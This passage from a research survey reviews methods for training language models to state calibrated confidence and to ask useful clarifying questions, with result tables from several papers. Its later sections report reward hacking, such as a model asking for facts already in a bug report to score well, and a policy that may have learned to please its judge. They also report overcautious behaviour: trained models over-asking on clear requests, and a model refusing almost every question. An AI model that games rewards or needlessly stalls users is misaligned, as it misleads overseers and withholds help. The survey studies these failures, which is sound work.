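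Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by rewarding only the confidence rating that the model gives after its answer. The model therefore can't improve its reward by changing the answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. On TriviaQA, this training lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

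The benefits carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, it stayed close to 0.29, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The ratings on those questions became better at separating right answers from wrong ones but were still inaccurate as percentages.

### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can still tell it how its answers will be scored. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asks for a confidence rating and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If a model's confidence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is 2p − 1, so a model that maximised its expected score would answer only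 when 2p − 1 exceeded 0.4, or when p was above 70%.

They tested the prompt on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts:

| Model | Instructions | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Just answer | 97% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Just answer | 99.9% | 44.4% |
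| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Say "I don't know" if unsure | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Just answer | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The simple instruction made Llama refuse almost everything, which is as indiscriminate as hedging every answer. To check whether I-CALM's abstentions were better targeted, Zong and colleagues made the models guess after each "I don't know". GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right.

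The confidence rating mattered for this balance. Without it, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions. A simpler approach that also uses ratings is to collect an answer to every question and discard the answers with the lowest confidence. When both methods kept the same number of answers, this approach left slightly fewer errors than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, but more for Gemini and Llama.

The models did not use the point values to calculate when to answer. In a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they offered 40 points for "I don't know", answering could never score higher than abstaining, yet the model still answered 68% of the questions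 it would have got right. The point values therefore shift a model's general willingness to abstain but don't set a reliable threshold, so a developer has to find suitable values by trial and error.

### Answers that have no key

Scoring rules only work when an answer can be marked right or wrong. Many requests to an assistant, such as for advice on a difficult conversation or an explanation of disputed evidence, have no answer that can be marked this way. A long reply may also contain twenty claims, each warranting a different level of confidence, whereas Tan and colleagues' theory covers a single answer that is either completely right or completely wrong. They also leave open how to reward a reply when the information needed to answer is missing. A model could say with 100% confidence that there isn't enough information, or guess with a confidence near zero.

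Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a reward model could decide whether an answer is correct. The model would then learn to predict the judge's verdict, including its mistakes. Among GPT-4's hedged answers in the EMBER test, GPT-4o accepted 73.7% of the right ones and 11.4% of the wrong ones. If such a judge marked hedged answers during training, an answer with an 80% chance of being right would pass only 0.8 × 73.7% + 0.2 × 11.4%, or about 61% of the time. The squared-error penalty would teach the model to state 61% confidence, so the judge's bias against doubt would make the model underconfident.

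A developer can reduce this problem by removing the confidence statement before the answer is scored, as PPO-C does. This works when the confidence rating is on its own line, but removing doubt is much harder when it is part of the content, as in an explanation of an uncertain diagnosis.

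## Rewarding clarifying questions by the outcome of the conversation

A developer can score a clarifying question by letting the conversation continue and judging how it ends, since the question can't be marked right or wrong on its own. Zhang and colleagues did this for short factual questions with double-turn labels, which look one reply ahead. Other methods train the policy on the outcomes of longer conversations about writing, programming or bookings.

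### Crediting a question with what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give each reply a reward that depends on the turns after it:

1. The policy writes a candidate reply to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the policy can't see. It answers the reply, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns.
3. A formula scores the whole conversation, including the earlier turns.
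4. The program samples three such continuations, and the candidate's reward is their average score.

The formula is

score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success means that a program passes its tests, a mathematics answer is right, or a document closely matches a target article. The second term penalizes the tokens that the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. For interactivity, an AI judge rates how well the assistant engages with the user on a scale from 0 to 1.

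In the programming task, λ is 0.0005. In an invented example, an assistant guesses what the user wants, and the conversation reaches 1,600 tokens with a failing program and an interactivity rating of 0.3. The score is 0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5. If the assistant asks first, and the conversation reaches 1,300 tokens with a working program and a rating of 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.65 + 0.5 = 0.85. The question gets a higher score than the guess even though it contains no code.

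Wu and colleagues describe a real case in which a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code immediately, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about such choices first. An AI judge that rated only the immediate helpfulness of each reply preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When scoring took the next two or three turns into account, the question scored much higher than the code. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it compares a question with a direct answer to the same ambiguous request, which research on single-turn scoring mostly doesn't do.

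Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and tested it with simulated users. They compared it with the untrained model and with the untrained model under instructions to ask questions:

| Model | Match with target document (BLEU) | Programs that passed | Mathematics answers right | Interactivity in writing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Untrained, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
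| CollabLLM (online DPO) | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The paper's headline figure is an 18.5% improvement in task performance, but this is relative to low starting points. On 200 mathematics problems, the trained model got 33 right and the prompted model got 25. Interactivity rose much more, but that is weak evidence that the questions were useful, because training rewarded interactivity directly and the judge's instructions reserve the top rating for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions.

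A comparison of rewards on the writing task tests the idea better. Scoring task success, length and interactivity immediately after the reply gave worse results than applying the same formula after some simulated turns. Looking ahead therefore seems to improve results beyond what a broader single-turn score achieves.

### A test with people

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. With CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good (9 to 10 out of 10), compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher, and people spent 10.4% less time on the task.

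People took 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the assistant that had only been told to ask clarifying questions, which implies that they took about 6% longer with that assistant than with the ordinary model. One participant complained that this assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". Training on outcomes therefore seems to have taught CollabLLM something about which questions to ask, although one of its users also complained of having to repeat information.

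However, the study's design probably favoured questions. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so questions could not delay anyone who would otherwise have accepted the first draft and left. They also rated their own documents, and the experiment with smart locks and apartments suggests that people check a result less carefully after answering questions about it. Ratings from independent readers would have been stronger evidence that the documents were better.

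### Points for each missing fact

Running simulated conversations for every candidate reply takes a lot of compute, and the final score doesn't show which question helped. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) therefore scores each turn against a list of what the model needs to find out.

Their benchmark, AskBench, starts with ordinary exam questions. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure has acute chest pain, and the question asks for a diagnosis from his heart trace. A language model rewrites this as a question about "a patient" with chest pain and lists the details it removed. During training, an AI judge with access to the list gives these rewards:

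| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about the whole list | 1.0 |
| Last | Gives the right answer | 1.0 |
| Last | Gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

"Can you tell me more?" would probably lose 0.8 points, while asking the patient's age would earn 0.8. A question that also covered his medical history, the onset of the pain and the trace would earn only 0.2 more. The scheme strongly encourages the model to ask something relevant but only weakly encourages it to ask everything at once.

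Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with these rewards. On questions with missing details, its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. It obtained every item on the list before giving 67.9% of its final answers, up from 21.4%. It asked a question after it already had every item in 3.0% of conversations, up from 0.3%.

The lists may overstate what a model needs to ask. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the same questions correctly, but it had obtained every listed item before only 12.4% of its answers. Either many of the missing details didn't affect the answer or the model could guess them. A policy trained to collect every listed item would then ask some questions that a stronger model could skip.

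A second version of the benchmark adds confident false claims to a question, such as a wrong account of how a diabetes drug works. Zhao and colleagues trained another policy to correct these claims before answering. The policy corrected all of them before 89.4% of its answers, up from 18.8%, but it asked a redundant question in 46.3% of conversations. Its accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 44.3% for the untrained model and 62.8% for the policy trained on missing details.

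### Asking too much

Both training methods made models ask too many questions when requests were clear. Wu and colleagues tested a CollabLLM policy trained on programming with questions about short passages, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the untrained model, but answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, the trained model does better only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous. If a tenth are ambiguous, training raises the share of wrong choices about whether to ask from 17% to 30%.

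The AskBench policies showed the same tendency on a set of tasks for AI agents. The untrained model answered every clear task directly, while the two trained policies did so on 62.5% and 50% of them. The evidence is thin, because there may have been only eight clear tasks: all the published rates for them are multiples of one-eighth. If so, the two trained policies answered three and four fewer tasks directly than the untrained model.

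The choice of training requests probably contributed. Wu and colleagues instructed their simulated writers to start with vague or incomplete demands, and Zhao and colleagues trained on questions they had altered. Their reward formula also has no exception for a request that needs no clarification. A policy trained this way gets little practice at recognising when it should just answer. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) address this for questions about images in *Clarify or Answer* by training a separate model to decide whether to ask. They train it on equal numbers of questions that do and don't need clarification.

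A suitable test has to count both kinds of mistake. The benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* gives 1 point for identifying what the user meant, then subtracts points for the tokens the assistant uses and for moves such as irrelevant or redundant questions. It also calculates regret, which is how far a model's reward falls short of a reference strategy's. Regret is normalised so that 0 means the model matches that strategy and 1 means it does no better than answering immediately.

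| Model | Meaning identified | Reward | Average turns | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 0.66 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 0.44 | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 0.66 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | −4.24 | 4.1 | 8.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2% | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.67 |

Llama 4 Scout's success rate was almost the same as GPT-4.1's, but it earned little more than it would have if it had never asked. DeepSeek V4 Flash identified the fewest meanings of the five models and still earned more than Llama. K2Think V2's cost per turn was about eleven times Llama's, so its reward was low mostly because of how much it wrote in each turn, and less because it asked too often.

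### Fewer questions for programming tasks

A software bug report can lack many details, and an agent may have to attempt the whole repair to find out whether a question helped. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) considered training on the outcome of each repair too computationally demanding, since an attempt could take up to 30 steps. They instead used the outcomes of earlier repairs to design a reward that requires less computation.

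They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and measured how an agent's success changed. Error messages and descriptions of the failure seemed to matter most, although the uncertainty was too large to establish a firm ranking. The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

- how many ask for something that the report doesn't already contain
- how many differ from one another and from questions about other reports
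- how many the user could answer, judged by whether the full report contains the information
- how useful the requested kind of information had been in the earlier repairs.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, asks all its questions before a separate agent starts work. On 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 answering as the user, the results were:

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
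|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report supplied | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. It fixed the bugs in only three more reports, so the two are best regarded as equal at fixing bugs. CLARITI's questions recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information, compared with slightly over two-thirds for GPT-5's.

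When the reward didn't account for whether the user could answer, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions at all. Even with the full reward, only about 37% of its questions were about information that was missing from the short report and present in the full one. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, GPT-5 nano asked only for information already given, and CLARITI asked nothing.

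### Asking when the answer is worth its cost

An assistant can also weigh each question as it comes up. In the earlier example about *Annie*, asking made sense if the expected gain in success outweighed the burden of an extra turn. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system in which a language model estimates both.

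In its question-answering tests, REVOIR lists five things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It drafts an answer and estimates how good that answer would be under each meaning. It then writes several possible questions, simulates the replies, updates the weights and estimates how good its answer would be afterwards. It asks the best question only if

expected value after the reply − cost of the question and reply > value of acting now

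Messages within a word limit carry no penalty, and the penalty rises to 1 as a message grows to twice the limit. A developer can therefore make the assistant more or less likely to interrupt by changing the limits, without retraining it.

A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty most. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses this approach to create training data. It gives a request to several language models, groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are more divided. An entropy of 0.45 or more suggests that the request needs clarification. With five models, one differing answer would be enough, since the entropy would be about 0.50. A language model then checks whether the request itself lacks information. This second check matters because models can also disagree about a question that is clear but hard.

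Reducing uncertainty isn't always useful. REVOIR would assign no value to a question whose answer can't change the recommendation, as in the earlier task of choosing an apartment for a group. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4 mini, uncertainty-based methods came close to REVOIR in answer quality but used 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR also did well in simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned for the task, which satisfied 44%. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50%, nearly the same as an assistant that always asked, but asked one-eleventh as many questions.

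A question's value also depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. When simulated users could reject an answer and explain what was wrong, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the methods compared with it asked more. A user can easily correct a wrong film recommendation, but a correction may come too late if the assistant has deleted a file.

### Simulated users

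These results depend heavily on how the simulated users behave. Wu and colleagues told theirs to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes, but to provide the necessary information whenever the assistant asked for details. The AskBench user is given every item on the list and reveals whatever the assistant requests. CLARITI's user has the full bug report. Real people may not know the answer, may misunderstand the question or may give up.

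If simulated users are too helpful, training will reward questions too much. Suppose an assistant's best guess is right for 85% of users, a useful reply would raise this to 100%, and an extra turn lowers the reward by 0.10. With a simulated user who always replies usefully, asking raises the expected reward by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. If only 60% of real users reply usefully and the assistant falls back on its guess for the rest, the success rate rises by only 0.09, so asking lowers the expected reward by 0.01. A policy trained in the simulation would learn to ask when it should answer.

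*One More Turn, Less Regret* varied the user simulator's instructions to measure how much the user's behaviour affects reward. With cooperative users, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick earned almost the same reward, about 0.57 and 0.56. With users who contradicted themselves, Qwen's reward fell to 0.40 and Llama's to 0.49. A test with only cooperative users would have missed this difference. The paper leaves validation of the simulator with people to future work.

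Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared parts of their simulation with human judgement. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases (81%), and with the automatic rating of answer quality in 41 of 57 (72%). This agreement is reasonable, but it only covers judgements of answers, so it doesn't establish that people would reply to a clarifying question as readily or as clearly as the simulator.

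### Judges and loopholes

Many of these rewards depend on an AI judge's rating of the question, which introduces another source of error. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to rate each question for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity, and gives the model further points for marking its reasoning and its question in the required format. The reward has no term for completing the user's task.

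In simulated travel and restaurant bookings, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's task completion rate from 25.6% to 46.2% and shortened the average conversation from 8.1 turns to 5.8. But DPO that preferred successful conversations with questions over failed ones without them did almost as well, at 45.7%, so the judge's ratings may have added little. The format reward is also lower when a reply contains no question, whether or not one is needed. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not penalise unnecessary questions and warn that a model could exploit this.

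Cao and colleagues' reward has similar loopholes. A question earns 0.5 points for ending in a question mark and staying under 50 words, up to 0.3 for expected words such as "which" and "country", and 0.3 for not closely repeating the original. It can therefore earn 1.1 of the possible 2.6 points without helping. Another 0.5 points depend on whether the user's reply changes the final answer, with no check that the new answer is better, so a question that correctly confirms the model's first guess loses 0.3 points. The remaining point is for resembling a question that people had approved, which should discourage the worst abuses.

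Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a model that exploited such a loophole. Without the check for redundancy, the model asked for facts already in the bug report. For example, it might ask for the exit code of a failed build when the report had given it. The user could always answer these questions, so they scored well on the later criteria without producing new information. The model also relied on stock questions that suited almost any bug, which is why the reward includes a check for variety.

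Judges also agree less about questions than about answers. When Zhao and colleagues had three AI judges score 50 AskBench conversations, each pair agreed in 96% to 98% of cases on whether the final answer was right, but in only 60% to 80% on the scores for the questions before it. A policy trained with one judge could therefore learn habits that another would penalise.

In AskBench, the same Qwen3 model acted as the judge during training, played the user and graded the main tests. A different judge also ranked the trained policy well above the untrained one, so the improvement on incomplete questions was probably real. But the policy trained to correct false claims also scored 99.2% on ordinary medical exam questions, up from 65.3% before training and above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Those questions had nothing missing, so the jump can't have come from better clarification. Medical questions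 in the training data may have helped, or the policy may have learned to write answers that this judge accepts.
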